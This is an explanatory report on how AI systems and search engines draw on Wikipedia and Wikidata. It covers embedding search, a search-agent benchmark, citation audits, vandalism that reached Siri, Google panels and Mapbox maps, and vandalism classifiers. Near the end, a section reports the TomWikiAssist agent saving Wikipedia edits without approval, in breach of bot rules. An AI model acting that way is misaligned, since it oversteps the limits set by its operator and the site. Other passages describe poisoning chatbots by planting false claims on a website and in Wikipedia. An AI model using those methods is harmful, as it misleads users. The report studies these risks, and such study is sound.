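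Without tools, ChatGPT often replied that Oregon was founded "later, in 1876". With the Wikipedia tool it gave no answer, because the opening paragraphs of the articles didn't contain the facts. The comparison with Wikipedia fairly illustrates the value of structured data, since Hofstadter's Wikidata item lists his university as a separate statement, however far down his Wikipedia article it appears. The comparison with the unaided model is less convincing, because that model had both dates right but put them in the wrong order. A database can't fix that reasoning error, and current models would rarely make it.

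Erenrich's tool needs a name to search for. The Wikidata Embedding Project of October 2025, a collaboration between Wikimedia Deutschland and the companies Jina AI and DataStax, can start from a description instead. Its software writes out each item's label, description and statements as a short text and converts that text into a list of numbers, or vector. It converts a question in the same way and returns the items whose vectors are closest to the question's. The chatbot then looks up those items' statements by QID.

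A search for "woman who advises on river floods" could thus find an item that says only "hydrologist". The project also supports the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets chatbots call outside tools, so developers can connect it to different assistants without writing a special program for each.

The method finds entities that resemble a description, which is awkward for identity checks because the people most easily confused are those who resemble each other, such as two hydrologists from the same university. It also returns the nearest items even if none is the right one, so a search for someone Wikidata has never recorded still produces candidates. The vectors come from a stored copy that was about a year old at launch, so a recently created item could not appear in the results, although a program that looked up an older item would get its current statements.

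### Search agents on a frozen Wikidata

In October 2026, *Wikidata Search Traces*, by Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues, tested how well models manage with such access. Wikimedia Switzerland helped fund the work, and Wikimedia Deutschland collaborated closely on it. The models searched a February 2026 snapshot of Wikidata, with about 48 million items and 262 million facts connecting them, using 13 functions. These could find an item by name, list its statements, show their references or follow its links to other items.

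Half of the 100 test questions named an entity and asked for one fact about it. The other half were "multi-hop", meaning the model had to identify several unnamed entities on the way to the answer. To build a multi-hop question, a program started with an answer, such as a particular motor race, and described it using named entities: the race took place at the Circuit de Monaco and belonged to the 1986 Formula One World Championship. The program then replaced names with clues, one at a time, so "Circuit de Monaco" became a street circuit for auto racing.

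The program checked each replacement in the database. The clues had to fit the intended answer and no other item, and removing any one of the new clues at that point had to let at least one other item fit. Every question therefore described exactly one entity, whereas few emails signed "Ruth Calder" contain enough detail to identify one person.

The team compared direct tool calling with a code-based version. In direct tool calling, the model calls a function and the whole result, up to a limit, enters its conversation. In the code-based version, the model writes short Python programs that call the functions, keep the results in variables and print only what the model selects.

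| Model | Way of working | One-fact questions (of 50) | Multi-hop questions (of 50) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Code | 46 | 28 | 74 |
| gpt-6-luna | Code | 42 | 19 | 61 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Direct calls | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | Direct calls | 37 | 13 | 50 |
| gpt-6-luna | Direct calls | 40 | 9 | 49 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Direct calls | 31 | 10 | 41 |

Code helped both models tested with it, and the best score went to Qwen3.8-27B, which anyone can download and run on a single graphics processor for an estimated four cents a question. Code let the models search far more widely. On an average multi-hop question, gpt-6-luna made 15,575 database calls through code, compared with 13 when it queried the database directly, while using a similar amount of text. Because the number of calls differed so much, the scores don't separate the benefit of tidier evidence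 from the benefit of searching more.

The models did not always recognise the right entity when their searches found it. With code, gpt-6-luna's searches reached the right item in 35 of the 50 multi-hop runs, but it answered only 19 correctly. Qwen3.8-27B reached the item in 39 runs and answered 28 correctly.

These were small, cheap models working at a low reasoning setting, so current AI could score higher. The team didn't test any model without Wikidata, so the results don't measure how much the database added to what a model remembered. Two other features of the design matter more for identity checks. The team told the models that every question had an answer and to continue until they found it, but an identity check should often end with "none of these". The program also took the correct answers from the Wikidata snapshot itself, so a model would have scored a point for repeating an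 error in Wikidata and lost it for giving the right answer.

### What AI systems cite

Companies that won't describe their sources still reveal some of them, because chatbots with web search include links in their answers. Two audits in 2026 counted these links, and their figures for Wikipedia seem far apart at first.

In *Synthetic Sources*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions that people had put to other AI systems, in English, about politics, health and the environment. They left out questions that concerned only countries other than the United States. The 2,848 answers linked to 26,266 different pages on 7,675 domains. English Wikipedia was the most cited domain, with 1,189 citations, or 15.2% of those that went to the 25 most cited domains.

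In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems, six of them Chinese, in March 2026 with 120 questions each in Chinese and English. The questions covered product recommendations, technical details, news and opinions, and the systems gave 17,211 citations in response. ChatGPT cited Wikipedia more than any other domain, in about 48 of its 1,512 citations (3.2%). Google's AI search and Grok cited Reddit most, and Perplexity cited YouTube most.

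The 15.2% is Wikipedia's share of citations to the 25 leading domains in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, and those domains received only 23.8% of all citations. The rest went to thousands of sites, 59.1% of which appeared just once. Wikipedia therefore received about 3.6% of all citations (0.152 × 0.238 = 0.036). Liu and colleagues found a similar share, 3.2%, for ChatGPT, though the closeness is partly luck, since one figure pools four systems answering questions about health and politics and the other describes one system answering questions about topics including leggings and software. Neither audit concentrated on questions about who somebody is, for which Wikipedia's share would probably be larger.

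Wikipedia's 3.6% share was the largest of any site, just ahead of the 3.3% for PubMed Central, a US government library of medical papers. Software for detecting AI-written text flagged about 16% of all the pages the researchers could test, but only 15 of 1,180 Wikipedia pages (1.3%).

Citations are a poor measure of how much an answer depends on a source. In Chen and Koudas's tests, ChatGPT's model consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. It could have used a Wikipedia article among the other 23 to work out which of two companies the user meant, without citing it.

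A link also doesn't prove that the page shaped the answer. Liu and colleagues published articles about things they had invented, planted distinctive details in them, and checked whether AI systems' answers linked to the articles or contained the details. Once a system had begun to cite the articles about an invented product, 36.4% of its later answers linked to them but only 4.7% contained any of the details. For an invented concept with no competing material, the figures were 62.9% and 32.2%. Eight of the ten systems cited that concept within a week, after ordinary posts on sites that let almost anyone publish. Someone who wanted a false biography to appear in chatbot answers might therefore not need to get past Wikipedia's patrollers.

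When a chatbot answers from what its model learned in training, the answer doesn't link to the source. Chen and Koudas found that, for 46% of the brand mentions that ChatGPT's model made without prompting, no cited page named the brand. Some of those names may have come from pages it read and didn't cite, but the model also favoured brands that it would have recommended without searching. A model can state where Douglas Adams was born without citing anything. It may have learned this from Wikipedia, from one of the many sites that copy Wikipedia, or from an obituary, and even its developers would struggle to say which. Chatbots would still rely on what they had learned from Wikipedia even if they stopped linking to it.

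Wikidata's role is even harder to see. It isn't among the 25 most cited domains in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit. Its licence doesn't require credit, so a company could use it to work out who every name it handles refers to without ever showing a link.

### The right text beside the wrong person

In June 2021 a former colleague told Hristo Georgiev, a software engineer living in Switzerland, that Google was presenting him as a serial killer. A search for his name brought up a knowledge panel with his photograph above a Wikipedia description of another Hristo Georgiev, a murderer whom Bulgaria had executed in 1980. The Wikipedia article didn't contain the engineer's picture. Google's software had combined his photograph with the article's description. The engineer described the mistake on his blog, the post spread quickly, and Google corrected the panel.

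Google's *About knowledge panels* suggests how this could happen. Some of the images in a panel come automatically from Google's image search, which collects them from across the web. A program that looked up a description and a photograph separately under the same name could pair one person's description with another's photograph, even if every source was correct. Google's usual remedy is to let the subject of a panel claim it and ask for changes, but the subject of this one had been dead for four decades. The engineer could use only the feedback link that Google offers to everybody.

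Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton in Canada, lost work because of a similar mistake in December 2025. Google's AI Overview, the summary that a language model writes above the search results, falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. The Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert it had booked him to play that month. MacIsaac told reporters that the summary had confused him with another man in the region with the same surname. The First Nation apologised to him, and Google changed the summary.

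No Wikipedia editor could have prevented either error, since there was nothing to revert. But victims can discover an error in a panel more easily than one in generated text. A panel is fairly stable, so Georgiev's colleague could see the error and tell him about it. Generated text can change with each search. When Chen and Koudas sent ChatGPT's model the same question twice in one day, the pages it cited overlapped by only 15%. Google's system may be more consistent, but MacIsaac could not know how many people had read the false summary before the concert organisers did.

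Rijo (2026) reports in *Google moves AI Overviews for brand searches out of the main results* that Google now shows an AI Overview in place of the knowledge panel for some brand searches, including Apple and Coca-Cola. The marketing software firm Ahrefs found AI Overviews for 63 of the 100 brands it checked. So far the change applies only to companies, and large companies have staff who will notice a wrong description within hours.

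Google seems to have been removing people from its Knowledge Graph. Barnard (2026), in *Google's November Knowledge Graph update dropped 10% of person entities overnight*, reported that most of the lost entries were ambiguous or poorly defined, while established identities survived. Jason Barnard is a search marketer whose firm, Kalicube, helps clients get and keep knowledge panels, so he has unusually long records but also a commercial interest in readers worrying about their own panels. Kalicube's *Knowledge Graph Sensor*, which tracks 6,000 mostly American names, lists 5 November 2026 among its recent dates of unusual change, but it isn't an independent check. Google's help page says only that automated systems decide when a panel appears and that the company won't influence them.

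The loss also follows rapid growth. An earlier marketing analysis in Search Engine Land found that the number of people in the graph tripled in 2023. Many of those entries must have been thin, and software most easily attaches a stranger's photograph or job to an entry with little beyond a name.

Removing these entities can harm people who share a name with somebody better known. If Google dropped the younger Ruth Calder, whose record rests on her own firm's website, her name would lead only to the hydrologist. When both are listed, a program comparing them can at least detect that the match is uncertain. With only one left, a search for the software firm's owner could bring up the hydrologist's panel, with nothing in it to suggest that there is a second Ruth Calder.

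## False edits that reached Siri, Google and online maps

Unlike Google's mix-up of the two Hristo Georgievs, four well-documented errors in 2018 began with a false edit to Wikipedia, Wikidata or OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers draw and license for reuse. No one seriously defended these edits, unlike the rival descriptions of Taiwan that Wikidata's editors have argued over, and volunteers removed all four. But Apple, Google and the map company Mapbox had already picked them up.

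### Two wrong answers from Siri

In early July 2018, a teenager asked Siri how old Stan Lee was. Siri said that Lee, the Marvel Comics writer, had died on 2 July, but he was alive at 95. The boy's father, a journalist at the film site CinemaBlend, found no news of a death and got the same answer from Siri the next morning. O’Connell (2018) published the story in *Siri Is Telling People Stan Lee Died Yesterday* and later added that Siri was giving the right age again.

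Gizmodo's *Siri Erroneously Told People Stan Lee Was Dead* (2018) traced the error to Lee's Wikidata item, where a user called "&beer&love" had added a date of death. Editors reverted the change, and the episode seems to have lasted less than a day. Gizmodo did not say when the revert happened, so it is unknown how long Siri kept giving the wrong answer afterwards. Apple declined to comment. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Pintscher and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier error. After a 2017 edit to Bulgaria's Wikidata item, iPhone users who asked for the country's national anthem got the pop song "Despacito".

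On Thanksgiving Day, 22 November 2018, people who asked Siri "Who is Donald Trump?" saw a picture of a penis instead of the president's portrait. USA Today's *Don't ask Siri about Donald Trump today* (2018) reports that the technology site The Verge noticed first and that USA Today got the same result that evening. Three accounts had repeatedly put the picture into Trump's English Wikipedia article while other editors restored the portrait. The edits continued for about two hours and five minutes, according to a Wikipedia administrator quoted in iMore's *Apple swaps Siri to web results when Trump prank whacks Wikipedia*. The owners of two of the accounts had apparently lost control of them. Administrators blocked all three accounts and locked the article for two days so that only administrators could edit it.

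Apple first removed all of Siri's information about Trump and sent users to web results. The correct Wikipedia data came back later, according to an update to Mayo's *Siri is currently showing a very NSFW image*.

The two accounts differ on how the picture reached Siri. The administrator believed that Siri read Wikipedia more or less live, so its answer changed with each edit. Mayo thought that Apple had copied the article while the picture was in it and not yet refreshed the copy. He also found that the picture appeared in some regions and apparently not in others, which fits stored copies refreshed at different times better than live reading but doesn't prove that explanation.

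### "Nazism" in a Google panel

On 24 May 2018 an anonymous user added "Nazism" to the ideologies in Wikipedia's article on the California Republican Party. NDTV reported that another editor removed it a week later, and Vice, in *Google Started a Political Shitstorm Because of Its Over-Reliance on Wikipedia*, dated the removal to Wednesday 30 May. The next day, shortly before the state's primary election, Vice News saw that Google's knowledge panel listed Nazism among the party's ideologies, next to conservatism and market liberalism. Vice News asked Google about this, and Google removed the ideologies from the panel the same day. Quartz found that the California Democrats' panel still listed theirs.

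Poynter (2018), a journalism institute's news site, blamed a different edit. Somebody added "Nazism" again on 31 May, and an editor removed it within a minute. Poynter assumed that Google had copied the article in that minute. The week-long edit is a much more likely source, because any copy made that week would have included it. NDTV also reports that the one-minute edit was made on Thursday afternoon, when it may have been a response to the news.

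Google told reporters that no employee had made the change. It said its systems usually catch vandalism before it affects search results, and that they would have corrected the error without intervention once they processed its removal from Wikipedia, but that the company had sped this up. The Wikimedia Foundation's statement, in Engadget's *Google search showed ‘Nazism’ as a California Republican Party ideology* (2018), added that readers could not see the vandalism in the article's text. The foundation did not explain how, but the vandalism may have been in a link whose visible words differed from its target. A program that follows links would then pick up what a human reader, and perhaps a patroller, would miss.

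The edit caused political trouble for the party and Google, but not for the anonymous editor. Kevin McCarthy, then the Republican majority leader in the House of Representatives, took the panel as further proof of bias against conservatives. Google told Poynter that more than 99.9% of the Wikipedia edits that show up in its panels are not vandalism. That is good filtering, since Wikimedia estimated that about 2.5% of all edits were vandalism. But Google didn't say how many edits reach its panels. If 100,000 did each day, a failure rate of just under 0.1% would still let through nearly 100 acts of vandalism.

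### A label that OpenStreetMap had already deleted

On the morning of 30 August 2018, New York City appeared as "Jewtropolis" in Snapchat, the bicycle-hire service Citi Bike, the property site StreetEasy and several other apps. Engadget (2018) reported that the name could switch back and forth as people zoomed in and out, and that not every user saw it. All the apps got their maps from Mapbox, which builds them partly from OpenStreetMap.

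The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018) reports that an OpenStreetMap user renamed the city and several of its landmarks on 10 August, and that volunteers quickly reverted the changes and blocked the account. When BuzzFeed News looked on 30 August, 20 days after the edit, OpenStreetMap itself had the right name. A member of the volunteer group that handles such cases told TechSpot (2018) that the companies showing the wrong name must still be using an old copy of the data.

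Mapbox said that one person tried to make more than 80 malicious changes and that its software held all of them for a human to check (Villarreal, 2018, *Hack causes major apps to show anti-Semitic name*). The false city name still got through, so the mistake probably happened during or after that check. A final comparison with the live OpenStreetMap would have exposed the false name, because OpenStreetMap had removed it weeks earlier.

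Once the complaints began, Mapbox removed the name within an hour, according to the statement NBC Boston published. Snapchat could only tell a user that its map relied on somebody else's data and that it was working with Mapbox. The volunteers who had fixed the error on 10 August could not fix it in either company's product.

### A false death in August 2026

Eight years later Google's panel failed in much the same way. At 09:47 UTC on 12 August 2026, somebody rewrote the opening of Sam Altman's English Wikipedia article to say that he had been assassinated in Seattle that day. A volunteer reverted the edit 42 minutes later, at 10:29. Meanwhile Google had added a date of death to Altman's knowledge panel, which still described him as "CEO of OpenAI". Users of X and Reddit spotted it, and one posted a screenshot at 12:36. tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died* gives these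 times, most of them from Wikipedia's public edit history.

Google again said that it had made no manual change and that vandalism of public sources can affect search. It didn't say when the false date disappeared. The date was gone by 20:19 UTC, when Android Authority's *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead* (2026) came out. The panel was therefore wrong for at most ten hours after the revert, and for at least two if the screenshot was taken just before its owner posted it. A second account put the death date back into the article for a few minutes at 12:39, which may have prolonged the error.

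Wikipedia's side is better documented. *Wikipedia editors save Sam Altman's life* (Kolbe, Bri and colleagues, 2026), published in the volunteers' newspaper, *The Signpost*, reported that several temporary accounts restored the false claim. Administrators then restricted editing of the page to accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits.

The false death date that Google showed for OpenAI's CEO came from its Knowledge Graph, not an AI Overview, according to tbreak. The OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO* (2026) lists the case in a database of AI incidents, which could give the impression that a chatbot invented the death.

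The evidence doesn't support reports that the same thing happened to a second AI executive the next day. In the blog post *The correction runs on a different clock*, onyxdigital (2026) describes reading six months of edits to that executive's article and finding no false claim of death. The story seems to have started with a single headline that named both executives.

### Why a revert leaves the copies wrong

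Wikipedia readers can see whether a doubtful claim has a footnote or a warning from editors, and who added it and when. Google's panel and Siri's spoken answer give only the claim. Magnus Pharao Hansen, a researcher and long-standing Wikipedia editor, told Poynter that people are sceptical when they are on Wikipedia but less alert when its text appears on another platform, and many don't know where it came from.

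A revert doesn't reach a company's copy until the next update either, and the delay is measurable in a few cases:

| Subject of the false edit | Time it stood in the source | How long copies stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|
| John Seigenthaler, US journalist, 2005 | May to September | Three weeks after the correction, on Answers.com and Reference.com |
| California Republican Party, 2018 | About a week | Up to a day or so after the revert, on Google |
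| New York City, 2018 | Short; volunteers reverted it promptly | Until 20 days after the edit, at Mapbox |
| "Black Tom" explosion of 1916, edited in 2022 | About 5 minutes | At least 12 days, on DuckDuckGo and Qwant |
| Sam Altman, 2026 | 42 minutes | At most ten hours after the revert, on Google |

The figures for Seigenthaler, whom a hoax biography linked to the Kennedy assassinations, come from the onyxdigital post. Those for Black Tom, a munitions depot near New York that German agents blew up, come from flyingpenguin's *Wikipedia Vandalism on “Black Tom” Entry* (2022). How long a false edit stays in the source bears little relation to how long it stays in the copies.

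If a company copies an article once a day and a false edit stands for 42 minutes, the chance of copying the error is 42 in 1,440, or about 3%. The copy then stays wrong for a whole day. With one copy a month, the chance drops to about one in a thousand, but the error lasts a month. On average, either copy is wrong for 42 minutes per false edit, the same as a program reading the live page.

Over many false edits, a stored copy is wrong for about as much time in total as its source, if the timing of the copies is unrelated to the edits. Copying more often doesn't reduce that total. The copy has fewer errors, but they last longer, and volunteers can't correct them there. It seems unlikely that Google picked up the false edit about Altman, which lasted 42 minutes, by copying once a month. It probably checks prominent articles often, or reacts to new edits as they come in.

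A waiting period, like the one that would protect KnowPhish's list of websites, would let fewer false edits through. A company that accepted only facts that had stood in the source for 24 hours would have kept out the false edits about Altman and Black Tom, though not the one about the California Republicans. But a search company probably wouldn't want to show real deaths a day late. The onyxdigital post proposes two easier checks for deaths: require a second independent source, and never show a date of death beside a current job. The second check alone would have stopped Altman's panel, which showed both.

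These cases are known partly because all the recent victims were famous, and the press was already paying attention or began to within hours. Nathan Matias, then a researcher at Princeton, warned Poynter in 2018 that the danger was greater for subjects that get little attention. If a false date of death reached a panel about the younger Ruth Calder, the software-firm owner from the earlier example, she might first hear of it from a client.

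### Chatbots and a card-game champion

Nobody seems to have documented a case from 2025 or 2026 in which a chatbot or AI summary repeated a vandal's edit to Wikipedia or Wikidata. The onyxdigital post found no evidence that any language model had repeated the false report of Altman's death after the edit was reverted. That is weak reassurance, because errors in generated text are harder to spot than errors in a panel.

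In a deliberate test described in *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*, the security engineer Stoner falsely claimed to be the world champion of 6 Nimmt!, a 1994 card game that has no world championship as far as he knows. He chose it because perhaps ten worthwhile sources online would address who the champion was. He registered 6nimmt.com for about $12 and, with a language model's help, wrote a press release about winning the title in Munich in January 2025. Then he added a paragraph to the game's Wikipedia article. Several leading chatbots told him that he was the champion.

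The Register's *Yet another experiment proves it's too damn simple* (2026) attributes the deception to $12 and one Wikipedia edit. But Stoner had planted the claim on both his own website and Wikipedia, and the chatbots could have relied on either or both, so the result doesn't show that the edit alone would have been enough. Using both may have helped, since they could pass for independent sources. He was also filling a gap, which is easier than overturning a fact. By contrast, anyone who checked the claim that Altman had died would have found thousands of pages about a living man.

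Other recent hoaxes needed no Wikipedia edit. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, by Schneier, quotes a BBC journalist who says he spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. By his account, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating the claim within a day, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Smithsonian Magazine described how chatbots came to treat bixonimania as a real eye condition after researchers in Gothenburg invented it. In June 2026 DuckDuckGo's AI answers reported that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. According to the onyxdigital post, the software had combined a Reddit hoax, a fake local news site and a genuine report of a rabies death in Ohio.

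A hoax is harder to remove from a private website than from Wikipedia, because Wikipedia's patrollers can revert a false paragraph, while only the site's owner can take down a page like the hot-dog ranking.

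## How volunteers find false edits and AI-written text

Wikidata alone receives nearly 500,000 edits a day, too many for volunteers to read, so software ranks edits by how suspicious they look and people read the ones at the top. The ranking finds crude vandalism well but does much worse with plausible falsehoods from established accounts. Since chatbots arrived, volunteers have also had to look for fluent articles whose footnotes don't support them.

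### What happens to an edit

Wikipedia and Wikidata publish nearly every edit before anyone reviews it, though a few defences act earlier. Edit filters are rules that experienced volunteers write to catch known patterns of abuse. The software checks each edit against them before saving it, and can warn the user, flag the edit for attention or refuse it. Administrators can also protect a page, as they did when they stopped very new accounts from editing Sam Altman's article. They usually wait until trouble has started, because protection also shuts out the newcomers both projects depend on.

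Saved edits appear in the recent-changes feed, a public list of all changes. Patrollers compare the old and new versions of a page and revert bad edits. Careful patrollers then check the account's other edits. Other editors keep watchlists, which notify them of changes to pages they care about. Douglas Adams's item presumably has many watchers, but the item for the younger Ruth Calder, the software-firm owner from the earlier example, may have none. In that case, volunteers would have to spot a false edit to her item in the feed.

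Wikidata also lists statements that break a property's rules. *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli, 2017) gives the example of a cat listed as a human being's spouse. The list catches impossible values, but it would miss a seat in parliament falsely added to Calder's item, since a human being can hold one.

On Wikipedia, bots revert the most blatant vandalism within seconds. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker found that when such bots went offline, volunteers took longer to revert vandalism and readers viewed vandalised articles twice as often.

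### The 2017 classifier

Wikidata got comparable software in October 2015, when Sarabadani's team launched the first version of a classifier that scores each edit for the risk of vandalism. The team had asked Wikidata's editors which kinds of vandalism they saw most and received about 30 examples. The classifier therefore checks whether an edit changes a person's date of birth, gender, citizenship, sports team or picture, or changes an official website, which a phishing filter such as KnowPhish relies on. It also counts the labels, statements and references that the edit adds or removes, and checks whether the editor has an account, how old the account is, and whether it belongs to a bot or an administrator.

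To train and test it, the researchers took 500,000 edits that people made in 2015 and marked 622 of them as bad. An edit counted as bad if somebody reverted it and it came from a user without special rights. They left out merges of two items and edits that the software makes automatically when a Wikipedia page moves. They read a sample of 100 edits that met this definition and found that 68 were vandalism and 24 were honest mistakes that did damage. They trained the program on 400,000 of the edits and tested it on the rest. It caught 89% of the bad edits while cutting the number of edits that patrollers had to read by 98%.

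For example, those two percentages can be applied to a million edits, of which 2,000 are assumed to be bad. That assumption is realistic because the researchers found 17 acts of vandalism in a separate sample of 10,000 edits.

| | Bad edits | Harmless edits | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrollers read | 1,780 | 18,220 | 20,000 |
| Patrollers skip | 220 | 979,780 | 980,000 |

Patrollers who read 20,000 edits at random would find about 40 bad ones. With the classifier's help they find 1,780, but 91% of the edits they read are still harmless, so a person has to make the final decision. Another editor or a reader may notice some of the 220 bad edits that patrollers miss.

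Much of this saving would be possible without the classifier. Users with special rights had made 92% of the 500,000 edits, and the team's definition of a bad edit excluded all of those. All 622 bad edits were among 22,460 ordinary edits by other users. A patroller who checked only those 22,460 would have skipped 95.5% of the edits and missed no bad ones. The classifier's own contribution was useful but smaller than 98%. It cut the share of edits to check from 4.5% to 1.8%, and missed 11% of the bad edits in doing so.

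The researchers acknowledged that they had used some of the same facts about editors to label the edits and to predict the labels. When they checked the result on the sample of 10,000, all 17 acts of vandalism they found were among the 100 highest-scoring edits. But they read only some of the lower-scoring edits, so they may have missed well-disguised falsehoods there.

Without information about the editor, no setting of the program caught 75% of the bad edits and still saved patrollers work. With it, the program would rate an edit by an impostor who had used an account quietly for two years as much safer than one by a hydrologist correcting her own birth date on her first day. Sarabadani and colleagues said that using this information was probably unfair to newcomers.

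### The 2025 language-model system

Trokhymovych and colleagues built a successor that reads what an edit changes. It turns each change into a short line of text that begins with a word showing whether the editor inserted, removed or altered something. For Bulgaria's false anthem, the line would name Bulgaria, the property "anthem" and "Despacito". A small language model that covers about 100 languages scores each line. A second program combines the average score with facts about the editor and the edit, such as the account's age and the time since the previous change.

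The researchers began with edits people made between September 2021 and September 2023. They kept the edits somebody had reverted, except where users undid their own work or fought over a page, and added a random selection of the others. Of the resulting 4.8 million edits, they reserved the last three months for testing. An experienced editor also judged 1,000 of the test edits by hand, because patrollers sometimes revert good edits and overlook bad ones.

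To find 99% of the bad edits in the test set, patrollers would have to read 29% of all edits with the new system and 55% with the 2017 team's classifier, which was still in use. These figures are not comparable with the 1.8% from 2017. About 6% of the newer test edits were bad, dozens of times the share in the older data, and finding the last few bad edits takes far more reading than finding the first 89%. The new system also did better on the edits that the expert had judged.

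For identity checks, the most encouraging result came from a version that used only the content of the edit. It did about as well as one that used only information about the editor and the circumstances of the edit, which no earlier system had done. It was also the fairest. The 2017 classifier flagged unregistered users 5.7 times as often as registered ones, compared with 4.4 times for the full new system and 2.1 times for the content-only version. The researchers still preferred the full system because it caught more.

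The software does not check changes to qualifiers, which include the dates of an office, and this gap matters to the banks in the earlier section. If someone added a false end date to the deputy minister's post, the software could assess the edit only by the account that made it. Vandalism in other languages also survives more than twice as long on Wikidata as vandalism in English.

When the paper came out in 2025, the system still needed testing and a discussion among editors before anyone could switch it on. The team had also published the code, so volunteers can inspect it and vandals can use it to practise avoiding detection.

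### How a reuser can use the score

Each risk score applies to one version of a page, so it can be supplied with that version. Wikimedia's scoring service is open to the public. A program sends the number of an edit and gets back the probability that the edit is bad, usually in about half a second. Wikimedia Enterprise also includes a revert-risk score with the Wikipedia article versions it supplies to companies.

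On Wikimedia's own sites, volunteers use the number to sort the feed. This calls for a low threshold, since a harmless edit in the queue takes a patroller only a few seconds to check. A bot can also revert edits that score above a very high threshold, which has to be that high because no one reviews the edit first.

As a third choice, a company that copies the data can wait before using flagged edits. In the illustration, a search engine could hold back the 20,000 flagged edits for a day and take the other 980,000 at once. This would keep out most of the bad edits while patrollers checked the flagged ones, and would delay fewer than 2% of the good edits, whereas holding every new fact for 24 hours would delay them all. Neither KnowPhish nor OpenSanctions uses such a score in its published rules, and Google has not explained what it uses to catch vandalism.

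A low score is weak evidence that a statement is true. The programs learned from edits that volunteers had reverted, so they detect the kinds of bad edits that volunteers already catch. A tidy sentence with a reference, such as Stoner's claim to be a card-game champion, looks like thousands of good edits.

### English Wikipedia's rule against AI-written articles

Volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 after noticing articles whose style didn't match the rest of the site, according to WUSF's *Wikipedia editors publish new guide to help readers detect entries* (2025). That year the community rejected a general ban on AI as "too harsh" because many editors found the tools useful, according to the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects*.

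Editors then tightened the rules in steps, first letting administrators delete the most obvious cases without the usual week of discussion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* describes this change. For this, a page has to contain clear evidence of AI writing, such as a leftover sentence addressed to the chatbot's user or references to works that don't exist.

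The broader rule came on 20 March 2026. It prohibits "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content" on the grounds that text from models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude often breaks Wikipedia's core policies. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) lists two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest copyedits to their own writing, as long as they include no text that the model generated, and they may use one to help with translation.

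English Wikipedia's volunteers adopted the rule by consensus after a public discussion. The Wikimedia Foundation took no part in the decision, and other language editions make their own rules. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, holds a similar view to the volunteers'. He told the news agency AFP in June that AI could usefully alert editors to news they would otherwise miss, but was not trustworthy enough to edit directly (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

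TomWikiAssist, an AI agent, edited Wikipedia for some weeks in early 2026. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions. Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent, had told it to add what he thought was missing. The agent chose the articles and saved its changes without his approval. In early March editors identified it and blocked it indefinitely under an older rule, which requires anyone who runs a bot to get permission first. On 12 March a post on the agent's blog read, "I got blocked. Fair." People often credit the March rule with catching TomWikiAssist, but the block came before that rule.

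The same post complained about how editors had handled the matter. One of them had placed a string of text on a page, hoping to stop any agent running on Anthropic's Claude model, but it didn't work. Jacobs called the block an overreaction, and admitted to 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience.

According to the blog, the edits were accurate and properly cited. Even if they were, editors would have had to check each one to confirm this, while the agent could easily produce more. OpenAI's agents have also made edits without approval. PoliLoom, by contrast, uses a model to find facts but requires a person to accept each one.

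### How much of Wikipedia AI writes

The volunteers estimate that AI wrote about 20% of new English articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15 to 16% in early 2026. Other figures are much lower, mainly because researchers have counted different things.

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran two detectors over recently created articles. They set the detectors to flag only 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, and treated the share flagged among the new articles as a minimum. Wiki Education, an American nonprofit that helps university teachers set Wikipedia assignments, ran the commercial detector Pangram on every new article from its courses since 2022 and published the number flagged in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*.

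In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model revise old articles and noted which words became more common, such as "crucial" and "additionally". They then looked for the same shift in real articles up to January 2025, without using an AI-text detector.

| Estimate | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, late 2025 | New articles and drafts in English | About 20% |
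| Volunteers, early 2026 | New articles and drafts in English | 15–16% |
| Brooks and colleagues, 2024 | New articles in English | Over 5% |
| Wiki Education, since 2022 | New articles from its courses | 178 of 3,078 (5.8%) |
| Huang and colleagues, January 2025 | Old and new text in some subjects | About 1% |

Drafts include much that reviewers will never publish, which raises the volunteers' figures. The last figure covers old articles as well as new ones, which lowers it. It is unclear whether the fall from 20% to 15 or 16% means fewer people are submitting AI text, because newer models' writing is harder to recognise and people learn to remove the obvious signs. The March rule came too late to explain much of the fall.

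### What a detector can establish

Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, tested Pangram on several years of students' work before adopting it. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), he says that Pangram flagged nothing from before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. That is good evidence that the tool seldom flags human writing, at least when it resembles those students' work. The result doesn't show how much AI text Pangram misses.

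*TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) measured that problem for other detectors. Earlier tests mostly used whole articles that a model had written from a title, but editors who use models tend to give them smaller jobs, such as adding a paragraph from sources, summarising an article for its opening or making a biased sentence neutral. The researchers had six models do such jobs in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese, and paired each result with human writing.

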